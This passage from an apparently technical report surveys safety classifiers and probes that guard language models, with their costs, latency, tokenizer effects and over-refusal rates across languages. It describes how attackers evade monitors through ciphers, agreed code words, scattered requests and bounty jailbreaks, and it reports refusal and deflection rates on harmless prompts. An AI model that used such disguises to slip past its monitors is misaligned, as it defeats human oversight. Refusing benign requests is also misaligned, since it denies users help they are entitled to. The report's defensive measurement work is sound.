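| A language such as Somali | Enough Somali to recognize harm, or a good translation |
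| A standard encoding such as Base64 | The ability to decode it |
| A code that the user invented | The part of the conversation that explains the code |
| Ordinary words with an agreed second meaning | The part of the conversation that sets the meaning |

A sufficiently capable classifier can catch the first two forms from the answer alone, but even an excellent one may miss the last two unless it also sees the prompt.

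### Finished answers and streaming answers

Most chat services show an answer as the model writes it. A guard that reads only finished answers has the most context, but the service must either hold back the answer until the check is done or show unchecked text. A streaming guard checks the answer as it is being written, so it can stop a harmful answer partway through.

*SentGuard* (2026) releases each sentence of the answer only after checking it. A sentence gives the guard more context than a single token, and the user never sees unchecked text. But an encoded answer may have no recognizable sentences, so a service using this method would also need to limit the length of each piece it checks.

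The streaming version of Alibaba's Qwen3Guard adds two small classifiers to the last layer of a Qwen3 model (Zhao, Yuan and colleagues, *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, 2025). One labels the prompt once it is complete. The other labels each token of the answer as safe, controversial or unsafe, based on the conversation up to that point. To avoid reacting to a single odd token, the guard flags an answer only after two consecutive tokens are labeled controversial or unsafe.

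To train this guard, Zhao and colleagues had to find the token at which each harmful answer became harmful. They cut the answer off after each token and had several models continue it. A token counted as the starting point if at least 85% of the continuations were unsafe or controversial and a large model also judged the text so far to be unsafe. They labeled that token and everything after it harmful. Without the large model's check, a harmless opening could be labeled harmful just because the continuations tended to be unsafe.

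The table compares this guard with the version that reads finished answers, using F1 scores on PolyGuard's answer test. Both versions count controversial answers as unsafe.

| Language | 0.6B, finished | 0.6B, streaming | 8B, finished | 8B, streaming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75.7 | 76.1 | 78.4 | 76.6 |
| Chinese | 74.0 | 72.2 | 76.6 | 75.5 |
| Arabic | 75.8 | 71.4 | 77.2 | 76.0 |
| Russian | 75.9 | 74.5 | 78.2 | 76.8 |
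| Japanese | 73.6 | 67.8 | 76.9 | 73.0 |
| Korean | 75.2 | 69.5 | 77.8 | 74.5 |
| Eight other languages | 72.8 | 68.8 | 77.0 | 74.3 |

The smallest streaming guard scores no lower than its non-streaming version in English, but almost six points lower in Japanese and Korean. An operator that compared the two only in English would miss this drop. The test includes no low-resource languages, in which Zhao and colleagues warn that the streaming version may make more errors.

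A streaming guard also has to act in time. *Predict, Don't React* (Kavumba, Wataoka and colleagues, 2026) tested the 8-billion-parameter streaming guard on 813 harmful answers in which people had marked the first harmful sentence. The guard flagged 89.9% by the end of that sentence and 2.2% later, and it missed 7.9%. But in 91% of the answers the marked sentence came first, so the test provides little evidence about answers that start harmlessly and turn harmful later. When Zhao and colleagues included the model's reasoning before its answer, their guard detected about 67% of harmful cases within the first 128 tokens.

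Kavumba and colleagues trained their own guard to forecast harm instead of waiting for it to appear. For a prompt x and the first t tokens of an answer, y₁…yₜ, the training target is

v̂ₜ = (1/M) Σₘ O(x, y₁…yₜ, continuation m),

where O is another guard's harm score for the completed answer and M is the number of continuations. They used 16 continuations, four from each of four models. If nearly all of them turn harmful, the target is high even though nothing harmful has appeared yet. The 8-billion-parameter version flagged 92.6% of the harmful answers on time and missed 4.9%. On harmless answers that resemble harmful ones, its false positive rate was 4.5%, against 4.6% for Qwen3Guard, so the earlier warnings did not bring more false alarms on that test.

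A forecast may help with a disguised answer if the opening is still readable. But the training targets are a guard's scores of the continuations, and those scores would be poor if the continuations were in a code the guard can't decode.

### When an answer looks harmless by itself

If a user tells the assistant to call bank customers "guests" and their passwords "recipes", it might answer, "Tell each guest that the club needs their recipe by tonight." This looks like party planning to a classifier that sees only the answer, but the prompt shows that it is an attempt at fraud. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a similar case from its own tests, in which people got a model to call chemical reagents food flavorings.

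The prompt can look harmless too, for instance if the user scatters pieces of a request through a long document and asks the model to put them together. Separate classifiers for the prompt and the answer may then both miss the harm, because neither text looks harmful on its own. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Anthropic's 2025 design had both weaknesses.

Anthropic replaced the two classifiers with one exchange classifier, which evaluates the prompt first, then re-evaluates the conversation as each new batch of answer tokens arrives. The system stores its earlier computations, so it doesn't process the whole prompt again each time. Scattered requests often became detectable once the model began to reassemble them, because the result looked like the ciphers that the classifier had learned to block. Anthropic used its existing prompt classifier instead of training a new model, because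 it found that the classifier also worked well on whole exchanges.

To compare the designs, Anthropic paid people to look for ways to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A method counted as a serious vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight, each with at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answer. Participants found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 attempts against the separate classifiers (18.7 per million) and 2 in 226,000 attempts against the exchange classifier (8.8 per million).

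These counts are small. If both systems were equally easy to break, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have had a chance of p = 226/921, or about 25%, of turning up in the exchange classifier's test. The chance of finding two or fewer there would be

Σₖ C(15, k) pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁵⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.25, with k running from 0 to 2.

So a result this favorable would occur by luck about a quarter of the time. Even that calculation is valid only if the discoveries are independent, and one person may find several related methods.

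The protected models also differed, with the separate classifiers guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the exchange classifier guarding Claude Opus 4. The paper argues that this matters little, because earlier work found that robustness depends mainly on the classifiers. Discovery times, like the rates, favor the exchange classifier. Participants found four methods that got all eight questions answered against the separate classifiers, after an average of 27 hours by their own estimates, and one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The best argument for the exchange classifier is still that it has the information needed to interpret an agreed code, which an answer-only classifier lacks.

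### Sending only suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier

The exchange classifier cost 50% more to run than the pair it replaced, because a larger model now had to read the answers. Anthropic reduced the cost with a cascade, in which a cheap classifier reads everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a strong one. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, an earlier Anthropic study, give the cost as

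C = C₁ + f × C₂,

where C₁ and C₂ are the costs of the cheap and strong classifiers and f is the share of traffic that the cheap one escalates. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the cheap classifier cost about a third as much as the strong one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the strong classifier costs 1 unit per exchange, then

C = 1/3 + 0.10 × 1 ≈ 0.433,

and the cheap classifier accounts for 0.333 / 0.433, or 77% of the total. Halving the share of escalated traffic would therefore save only about 12%, while halving the cost of the cheap classifier would save 38%.

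The paper reports that the new system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Most of that reduction came from a newer strong classifier, which used three times less compute even without a cascade. The cascade therefore contributed a factor of about 1.8, less than the 2.3 calculated from the rounded figures above.

Escalating an exchange does not refuse it, so the cheap classifier can afford many false alarms. Its misses are more serious, because the strong classifier never sees them. The recall of the whole cascade is

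recall = r₁ × r₂,

where r₁ is the share of harmful exchanges that the cheap classifier escalates and r₂ is the share of those that the strong one catches. Suppose that r₂ is 90% in every language, but that the cheap classifier escalates 95% of harmful exchanges in English and 60% in Somali. The cascade then catches 86% in English and only 54% in Somali. Improving the strong classifier could never raise the Somali figure above 60%.

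Cunningham and colleagues warned that attackers can also target the low-compute classifier. In their study of the two guards, Zhang and colleagues cite a mathematical result that no filter much faster than the model it protects can separate all adversarial prompts from harmless ones.

Participants in the bounty program found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 attempts against the cascade, a rate of 8.8 per million. None of their methods got answers to all eight questions at the required level of detail. But according to a footnote in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, experts outside the program did find universal jailbreaks for this system, with substantial effort and automated tools, so the bounty result doesn't show the limit of what a skilled group could do. The program's rules had also changed. Participants received practice questions and their grading criteria, and Anthropic had replaced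 four of the eight target questions.

### Reading the model's activations while it writes

With an activation probe, the screening stage needs much less compute because the probe reuses values that the protected model already computes. As with prompts, those values may represent the meaning of an encoded answer that a separate classifier cannot decode.

At each token t, the probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* takes the activations from all of the model's layers, joined into one long list ψₜ. It computes a score and turns it into a probability of harm:

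zₜ = W · ψₜ + b and pₜ = σ(zₜ).

Training sets the weights W and the constant b. A score of 0 means a 50% probability. For a model the size of Gemma 3 27B, the paper estimates that computing the score takes about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

Single tokens give noisy scores, so training uses the average of the last M:

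z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋ₘ₊₁) / M, with M = 16.

Suppose 15 harmless tokens score −2 each and one unusual word scores 8. By itself, the word would give a probability of harm above 99.9%. The average of all 16 scores is about −1.4, which gives about 20%, so the word does not trigger an alarm. A harmful passage raises many scores in a row, which raises the average enough to trigger one.

Averaging over too much text causes the opposite problem. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe that averaged over an entire prompt did worse than the smallest separate classifier they tested, since a short dangerous passage has little effect on the average of a long text. When the probe is in use, it therefore keeps a running average that gradually forgets old tokens,

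mₜ = αzₜ + (1 − α)mₜ₋₁,

where α sets how quickly it forgets. The system has to store only one number between tokens.

The training labels create another difficulty. Each label covers a whole exchange, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Imagine two answers that both open with "Thank you for your question", one of which later turns harmful. An ordinary loss function would push the probe toward a 50% probability of harm during the shared opening, although the opening is harmless in both. The paper's loss instead gives more weight to the tokens with the highest scores:

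L = Σₜ wₜ × BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ)), with wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ).

As in the loss for the 2025 answer classifier, y is the label and BCE is the penalty for a wrong prediction. τ, which is 1 in the paper, controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. For example, if an answer has smoothed scores of −2, −2 and 3, the last position gets 98.7% of the weight. The table shows the resulting loss for each possible label.

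| True label | Equal weights | Weights from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 1.43 | 0.08 |
| Harmless | 1.10 | 3.01 |

With equal weights, the loss heavily penalizes the probe for treating the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless. The weighted loss almost removes that penalty. It also penalizes confident false alarms much more heavily, which suits a streaming system because one alarm stops the rest of the answer.

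On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attempts to break Anthropic's systems, the best probe had an attack success rate of about 1.4%. It did better than the cascade's low-compute classifier and nearly as well as the strong one, with all three set to refuse 0.1% of the chats in WildChat. Removing the smoothing, removing the weighting, or using fewer layers made the probe worse. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

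Giving a probe some memory seems to help in other models too. *PGuard* (2026), a report from Alibaba, tested several small classifiers that read a protected model's activations. On Qwen3.5-9B, a version that judged each token separately had an average F1 of 79.5 on answers, while one that carried information forward from earlier tokens reached 86.0. These probes did not beat separate guards in every language test. On PolyGuard's answers in 17 languages, the best version scored 76.6 and the best separate guard scored 79.3.

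Tests on prompts suggest that probes have further limits. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another, and that probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sounded harmful. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained probes only on English and tested them in other languages. With harmless prompts that closely resembled harmful ones, the probes performed worse in languages with fewer resources. An operator should therefore test a probe on closely matched harmful and harmless prompts in Somali before relying on it in that language.

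### The production system

Anthropic's final design uses the probe to screen every exchange and a classifier built on Claude Haiku 4.5 to check the suspicious ones. For escalated exchanges, the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier.

With a threshold of 0, a probe score of 2 and a classifier score of −3 would combine to −0.25, and the answer would continue. The combined score includes the information the probe extracts from the activations, even when the classifier detects nothing wrong in the text.

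From December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, Anthropic ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in shadow mode, so its decisions did not affect users. The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges, and the full system flagged 0.05%. In a separate test, participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on about 198,000 jailbreak attempts. They found one serious vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no method got answers to all eight of the test's questions.

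| System | Protected model | Serious vulnerabilities / attempts | Classifier cost (older design = 100) | Traffic flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 / 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 / 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 5 / 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 / 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

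The saving in cost is far too large to be explained by rounding error, but the gain in robustness is less certain. If the first and last systems in the table were equally easy to break, chance would produce a difference this favorable to the newer one about 15% of the time.

The paper gives two baselines for the new system's 0.05% refusal rate. The text uses 0.38%, the increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured for their 2025 system. The table uses 0.073%, from a version of that system that Anthropic rebuilt for the comparison with a much stricter limit on false alarms. The new system thus flags 87% less than the original 2025 system and about 32% less than the rebuilt one. It flags slightly more than either the exchange classifier or the two-classifier cascade, but the measurement periods and protected models also differed, so the small differences among these three systems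 mean little.

Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so none of these figures is a false positive rate. The figures are low partly because the rules cover only a few weapons-related subjects. The broader PGuard classifiers flagged 2.3% to 2.8% of answers in ordinary text data, about 50 times the share that Anthropic's system flagged.

The training data for Anthropic's classifiers includes translations and ciphers, but *Constitutional Classifiers++* does not break down its results by language or encoding. A probe that worked well in English but poorly in Somali would produce almost the same overall results as one that worked well in both, as long as few participants tried Somali. To detect such a difference, Anthropic would have to run the same harmful exchanges in each language and report how many the probe escalates and how many the full system stops.

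A later Anthropic study, *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), does report separate results for some methods of disguise. The researchers applied 28 jailbreaks, 19 of them based on ciphers, to 25 harmful biology prompts and ran the exchanges through a classifier that Anthropic had deployed. Most methods almost never got through, but a few complex ciphers got through 52% to 92% of the time. An automated attack that searches for text the classifier misjudges got through 92% to 100% of the time on three Claude models. These figures count every exchange the classifier did not block, including any in which the model refused, so they are not attack success rates. They still show that the January tests' finding of no universal jailbreak did not remain true of deployed classifiers.

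### What disguise costs the attacker

A model may answer less well when it has to decode a request and encode its answer. *Constitutional Classifiers++* measured this on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% correctly when asked normally. Its score fell to 32.3% with one method of scattering the question and disguising the answer, and to 49% with another. Guessing among the four options gives 25%, so the first method removed most of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half. Exchange classifiers most directly target disguised answers that can't be interpreted without the prompt. Neither method disguised answers this way, so the effect of such disguises on accuracy remains unknown.

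The loss in answer quality varies widely between methods. *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025) reports losses of up to 91%, but no loss for one attack. It finds no clear link between how often a method succeeds and how much it reduces quality, so a defender cannot assume that the most successful attacks produce the worst answers.

More capable models also lose less. Zhu and colleagues measured the relative loss,

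loss = (normal accuracy − accuracy under the jailbreak) / normal accuracy,

on five sets of biology questions. For each jailbreak they tried ten ways of asking and kept the best result, as a persistent attacker would. Averaged over the jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1%, while Claude Opus 4.6, with its reasoning set to the maximum, lost 7.7%. By the same formula, the two methods tested on Opus 4 cost it 56% and 34%. Those figures come from a single way of asking, so part of the difference reflects the test and not the newer model.

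One reason for the improvement is that stronger models can decode ciphers that weaker ones cannot. In Zhu and colleagues' transcripts, successful decoding had a correlation of 0.79 with correct answers. Average losses were larger on tasks that require reasoning (21.8% on GPQA Diamond) than on tasks that require recall (12.0% on a test of biological knowledge). In a preliminary test on a longer agentic task, even a version of Opus 4.6 without safety training lost an average of 40%. Opus 4.6 lost only about 2% under the automated attack, because that attack leaves the question in plain text.

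Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on this loss when they argue that a model is safe. It offers even less protection against a request for a fraudulent message, which takes little reasoning and only has to fool someone. None of their 28 methods simply translated the question into another language, so the results do not show how large the loss would be for an attacker who asked in Somali.

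## Delay and computing cost

Every check takes time and computing. The user may wait longer for the answer to start, or see it pause or slow down once it has started, and the operator pays for the extra computing on each request. Delay and computing can change separately. For example, running a guard model on a second processor removes most of the delay but none of the computing.

### Reading is fast and writing is slow

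A language model reads all the tokens of a prompt together but writes its answer one token at a time. *HARISSA* (2026), a study of self-checks for models on local hardware, therefore calculates the time for an answer as

time = reading time + tokens written × time per token.

Its measurements come from one Nvidia A40 processor handling a single request at a time.

| Model | Reading the prompt (ms) | Writing each token (ms) |
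|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, 2B | 44.0 | 7.9 |
| Qwen 3.5, 4B | 82.5 | 17.1 |
| Qwen 3.5, 9B | 104.0 | 30.5 |
| Qwen 3.5, 27B | 222.8 | 49.6 |

The 9-billion-parameter model read a whole medical exam question in the time it needed to write three or four tokens. A guard that reads a prompt and outputs a one-word label therefore adds little delay. A translator is slower because it has to rewrite the whole prompt in English.

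### What has to finish before the model starts

A step must run before the main model if its result changes what that model receives or which model answers. Examples include decoding or translating a prompt for the main model and choosing a weaker model as a fallback. An agent that can send email or move money should also wait for the check, because those actions are irreversible.

An ordinary guard's verdict only determines whether the user may see the answer, so the main model can start at once while the service holds back the first words until the verdict arrives. *HaloGuard 1.0* describes a guard meant to run before the main model, which saves the computation of answering blocked requests. But if one request in 1,000 is harmful (an assumed figure), running the guard first delays 999 harmless requests to avoid generating one answer.

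Answer checks run while the main model writes. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a 0.8-billion-parameter answer guard that scores every token using one small added layer. Its predecessor wrote out a label, and doing that at every token of an answer would multiply the computation by the label's length. At the A40 speeds above, a 2-billion-parameter guard that produces scores would need about 8 ms per token, while a 27-billion-parameter main model takes 50 ms to write one. If the guard had its own processor, it would keep up with the main model, and each token would appear about 8 ms late. If the two models had to take turns on one processor, the guard would add 1.6 seconds to a 200-token answer.

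### Measured times for guards

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *BABELSAFE*, timed guards on prompts and answers from seven multilingual safety tests, using one A100 processor.

| Guard | Parameters (billions) | Average seconds per item |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 1 | 0.053 |
| BabelGuard, label only | 1.5 | 0.055 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8 | 0.111 |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.6 | 0.225 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 12 | 0.279 |
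| Qwen3Guard | 8 | 0.330 |
| CultureGuard | 8 | 0.400 |
| PolyGuard | 7 | 0.773 |
| BabelGuard, with reasons | 7 | 1.460 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 20 | 13.263 |

A guard model's size is a poor predictor of its speed. The smallest Qwen3Guard took twice as long as the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, most likely because it generates more tokens per verdict. The 12-billion-parameter guard's average falls to 0.211 seconds when one slow set of answers, which took 0.955 seconds per item, is excluded.

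The two slowest guards explain their decisions. The larger BabelGuard writes a label, the rules the text breaks and a short reason. It is a diffusion model, which can write several tokens at once, and it took about a third less time per token than an ordinary model of the same size with the same training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard reasons at length before it decides. It took 13 seconds, which is too long to hold back a chat answer.

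Slow guards can be worth the delay on hard cases. gpt-oss-safeguard caught 72% of prompts that hid a harmful purpose in professional language, compared with 3% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard. However, Zhao, Chen and colleagues gave gpt-oss-safeguard, but not Llama Guard, the relevant rule with each prompt. Without those rules, gpt-oss-safeguard averaged an F1 of 71 on six older test collections, while the small BabelGuard scored 79 in a tiny fraction of the time.

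Guards can also be much faster than those in the table. *Opir* (2026) presents classifiers that generate no text, with small versions designed to finish in under 10 ms on texts of moderate length. CREST, the guard for 100 languages, is also a classifier that generates no text. Bansal and Mishra say it is more than ten times faster than large guards, but they give no timings.

Some requests take much longer than the average. *Reflex-Guard* (2026) reports a median delay of 41 ms and a mean of 53 ms for one small prompt classifier, but a 99th percentile of 326 ms, which only the slowest 1% of requests exceed. The 99th percentile comes from just 100 prompts, so one or two slow ones determine it. Operators should still plan for slow requests, especially when several checks must all finish. If each of two independent checks is slow 1% of the time, at least one will be slow for about 2% of requests.

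### Measured times for translation

*TRAC* (2026), a study of faster translation methods, gives times for translating single sentences from Chinese into English. A Qwen model averaged 0.71 seconds and a Llama model 0.83. The study's own method, which uses a diffusion model, took 0.44 seconds. The HARISSA formula gives estimates similar to the Qwen and Llama times. For an English sentence of 26 tokens, it estimates about 0.53 seconds with a 4-billion-parameter model and about 0.90 with a 9-billion-parameter model.

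These delays are for translating one sentence at a time. A processor that translates many sentences together handles far more per second, although each sentence may wait longer. In *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), models of 4 and 8 billion parameters translated 1,012 sentences in about 8 seconds, or about 8 ms of processor time per sentence. A busy service can therefore use little processor time per sentence, even though each user still notices the delay.

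Specialized translators may help with low-resource languages. *AfriNLLB* (2026) reports that a 600-million-parameter translator produced 1,542 tokens per second from Amharic into English, and that a compressed version produced 3,454 with almost no loss in translation quality. These are rates of total output, not delays for a single prompt.

### One request through three designs

Suppose a user sends a harmless two-sentence prompt and gets a 200-token answer from a main model that runs at the speed of the 27-billion-parameter model above. Assume for now that her language needs as many tokens as English, so the prompt has 52 tokens.

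In the first design, a translator processes sentences one at a time, taking 0.71 seconds for each, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard then checks the English in 0.11 seconds before the main model starts. The second design replaces both steps with the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, which checks the original text in 0.33 seconds. In the third, Qwen3Guard runs on a separate processor while the main model works, and the service holds back the answer until the guard has finished.

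A common rule of thumb is that a model performs two operations per parameter for each token it reads or writes. The table assumes a translator with 8 billion parameters and leaves out the guards' instructions and labels. The times combine measurements from different processors, so they are only illustrative.

| Design | First word (s) | Answer complete (s) | Computing for checks (trillion operations) |
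|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 0.22 | 10.1 | 0 |
| Translation, then English classifier | 1.75 | 11.7 | 2.5 |
| Native guard, then main model | 0.55 | 10.5 | 0.8 |
| Native guard beside main model | 0.33 | 10.1 | 0.8 |

The main model needs about 13.6 trillion operations, so the native guard adds 6% and translation adds 18%. Running the guard in parallel adds only a tenth of a second to the user's wait. If the guard blocks the prompt, the operator wastes the computation used to read the prompt and generate about two tokens.

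The translation check could also run in parallel if the main model doesn't need the translated text. The first word would then appear after 1.52 seconds. By then the main model would have written about 26 tokens, which the service could show immediately, and the answer would still finish after 10.1 seconds. This would make the delay from translation much easier to tolerate.

### Why the same sentence costs more in some languages

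The extra tokens that make some languages look like codes to a filter also add delay and computation, because a model has to process every token. *The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) counted tokens in professional translations of the same 2,009 sentences. The table gives each language's count divided by the same tokenizer's count for English.

| Language | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 | Sarvam-30B |
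|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 1.57 | 4.43 | 1.31 |
| Mizo (Latin script) | 1.81 | 1.94 | 1.78 |
| Tamil | 1.98 | 6.11 | 1.47 |
| Punjabi | 2.62 | 7.26 | 1.54 |
| Odia | 5.01 | 9.73 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 13.72 | 8.93 | 1.81 |

Sarvam, an Indian company, built its tokenizer for these languages, and its low ratios show that most of the extra tokens are avoidable. A guard may also use a different tokenizer from the model it protects. A guard built on Qwen2.5, such as one version of PolyGuard, needs almost ten times as many tokens for Odia as for English, even if the main model's tokenizer handles Odia efficiently.

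Among African languages, Somide found that Swahili uses 1.54 times as many tokens per word as English on GPT-5's tokenizer, and Amharic 7.36 times as many. The Amharic ratio for whole sentences should be lower, because Amharic often expresses in one word what takes several in English.

Signe, Pilchen and colleagues (2026), in *To Each Language Its Tokenizer*, measured running time directly. A 7-billion-parameter model took 1.82 times as long to process Somali text with Llama 3's tokenizer as with a tokenizer made for Somali. The same comparison gave ratios of 1.93 for Swahili, 7.65 for Telugu and 1.00 for English. Each ratio compares two tokenizers on the same language, so it measures the time added by a poorly suited tokenizer, not the full difference in processing time between that language and English.

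A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary usually needs fewer tokens, but it can slow down a small model because the model has to score every entry in the vocabulary. On English text, a 0.5-billion-parameter model took 1.49 times as long with Gemma 3's large vocabulary as with a small English tokenizer, while a 30-billion-parameter model took 1.05 times as long. A guard that produces its verdict through a small added layer, as HaloGuard 2.0 does, can avoid this delay by leaving out the part of the model that scores the vocabulary.

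Suppose the user in the example writes in Odia and receives her answer in Odia. At GPT-4o's ratio of 5.01, her prompt has 261 tokens and the answer has 1,002. If the main model generates tokens at the same speed as before, the answer takes 50 seconds instead of 10. At Sarvam's ratio of 1.43, it would take 14 seconds. The table assumes that every model in the example splits Odia as finely as GPT-4o does.

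| Computing (trillion operations) | As many tokens as English | Odia |
|---|---|---|
| Main model | 13.6 | 68.2 |
| Native guard | 0.8 | 4.2 |
| Translator and English classifier | 2.5 | 5.8 |

Translation takes three times as much computing as the native guard in the first column but only 1.4 times as much in Odia, because the translator reads the long Odia prompt once and the classifier reads only the ordinary English translation. The delay from translating also changes little, since most of it comes from generating the English. The token count matters most for the answer, which the main model generates one token at a time.

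The delay from answer checks that hold back text also depends on the language. If a service released one sentence at a time, the user would wait about 1.3 seconds for the main model to write an average English sentence and about 6.5 seconds for the same sentence in Odia.

Customers who pay by the token also pay more in some languages. Arimbur and colleagues estimated that a hypothetical support service on GPT-4o with 100,000 chats a month would cost 56,640 rupees (about $600) in English and 283,601 rupees (about $3,000) in Odia, not counting any separate guard.

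### One-time and recurring costs

Translating prompts adds computing to every request, while a native guard needs most of its computing before it goes into service. Translating the training data is a small part of that. CREST's training data required roughly 360,000 translations, about 30,000 in each of 12 languages. *IndicGuard* (2026) describes a similar amount of data, about 33,400 entries in each of ten Indian languages. Assuming four sentences per example, a processor working at the batch speed above could translate all of CREST's data in about three hours. A service that translates every prompt would do the same amount of translation after about 360,000 prompts of that length.

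People cost more than processors. An operator may have to pay native speakers to check translations and label test prompts, and engineers to train the guard. If this fixed cost is F and the native guard saves s on each prompt, the guard pays for itself after

N = F / s prompts.

Translating the two-sentence prompt by itself takes 1.41 seconds of processor time, which costs about $0.0008 at an assumed $2 an hour. If F is $20,000 for one language, N is about 25 million prompts. Translating in large batches cuts the time to about 16 ms per prompt and raises N to about 2.3 billion.

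| Prompts in the language | Time to recover $20,000, one at a time | Time to recover $20,000, in batches |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 a month | 21 years | 1,900 years |
| 1 million a day | 26 days | 6 years |

On computing costs alone, building a guard for one language makes sense only if that language gets heavy traffic. A language with few users is cheaper to serve by translation, unless a guard trained on other languages already works in it. If the same $20,000 paid for a guard that worked in 100 languages, each language's share would be $200, and the guard would pay for itself after about 250,000 prompts per language, compared with translating prompts one at a time. The operator would still have to pay for testing in each language.

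The operator also pays the fixed cost again whenever it changes its rules and has to retrain the guard. Safety training for the main model adds no check to each request, but it also has to be repeated for each new model and may reduce the model's ability in mathematics.

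## Wrongful refusals and poorer service by language

Defenses can also make a service worse for legitimate users. Someone who asks an innocent question in Amharic may get a refusal, an answer that misses the point or a reply from a weaker model. An operator that tests only in English or looks only at overall averages may never notice these problems.

### Measuring over-refusal in one language

A test of over-refusal in Somali needs prompts that native speakers have all checked in advance and agree are harmless, to avoid disputed labels like those in MSafeTemp. The prompts should include everyday questions, which make up most traffic, and matched benign pairs, which a model is more likely to misjudge.

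The tester then runs the same prompts in Somali and English, and native speakers label each answer as helpful, refused or deflected. Counting only refusals would miss deflections, which are just as useless to the user. The tester should also run the prompts through both the model alone and the complete service, because testing only the model doesn't show a guard's refusals.

Small tests can't rule out low rates of over-refusal. Suppose a model refuses none of 300 harmless Somali prompts. If it really refuses a share p of such prompts, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. That chance is 5% when

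p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099,

so a true rate of about 1% is still plausible. As a shortcut, a test of n prompts with no refusals allows a true rate of up to about 3/n. Ruling out a rate above 0.05% would take about 6,000 prompts in that one language.

In *Position*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) propose that developers publish attack success and false refusals side by side for 20 to 25 languages, along with the largest gap from English. They would count a refusal as false if the request is legitimate under a policy that the language's own speakers have set.

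### Results for African languages

*TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested language models in seven African languages. Its harmless prompts come from JailbreakBench, a public English test that pairs 100 harmful prompts with 100 harmless ones on the same themes. For example, a harmless prompt about how to get an edge in online exams is paired with a harmful one about how to cheat in them. A native speaker of each language corrected machine translations of the harmless prompts, and GPT-4.1 labeled the models' answers. The African-language figures below are averages over Amharic, Hausa, Igbo, Chichewa, Swahili and Yoruba.

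| Model | Refused, English (%) | Refused, African languages (%) | Deflected, English (%) | Deflected, African languages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 45 | 41 | 13 | 27 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72 | 59 | 12 | 17 |
| Grok-3 | 32 | 31 | 17 | 32 |
| Grok-4.3 | 52 | 44 | 7 | 16 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 39 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46 | 42 | 16 | 28 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 46 | 38 | 13 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-3.2 | 48 | 39 | 11 | 32 |

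All eight models refused fewer harmless prompts in the African languages than in English, but they deflected more. On average, refusals fell from 48% to 40% and deflections rose from 13% to 28%. Speakers of these languages therefore got fewer helpful answers, though counting only refusals would have made them appear better served.

The refusal rates are hard to believe, because these models understand English well yet were counted as refusing or deflecting 60% of harmless English prompts. The prompts resemble harmful ones, which may explain some of the refusals, but the judge, GPT-4.1, may also have mislabeled some answers. Native speakers checked its labels only on answers to harmful prompts, where the labels matched theirs 80% of the time in Swahili, 57% in Amharic and 65% overall. Two newer judges, Gemini 3.5 and Claude Opus 5, reached only 70% and 68%.

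The judge, GPT-4.1, may count too many answers as refusals. It labeled 66% of five models' answers to the full set of harmful prompts as refusals, while native speakers in the human check labeled 35% of the same models' answers that way. The prompt sets differ, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. The increase in deflections is more convincing than any single refusal rate because it appears in every model.

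### Results for Indian and other languages

*IndicSafe* includes 125 harmless prompts in each of 12 South Asian languages. Many are plain factual questions, such as what the capital of Kerala is, so a refusal is clearly wrong. Mistral-7B v0.2, a small older model, refused 77 of the 125 Punjabi prompts (61.6%). The next highest rate was 33.6%, for Qwen1.5-7B in Hindi, which has far more digital text than most of the other languages. Llama 4, the only newer model among the ten highest results, refused 23.2% in Telugu.

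The better models, Grok-3 and GPT-4o Mini, refused the fewest harmless prompts. The paper gives no exact rates for them, but neither appears among the ten highest results, so both must have refused at most 21.6% of these prompts in every language. Across all models, 4% to 9% of the harmless prompts were refused.

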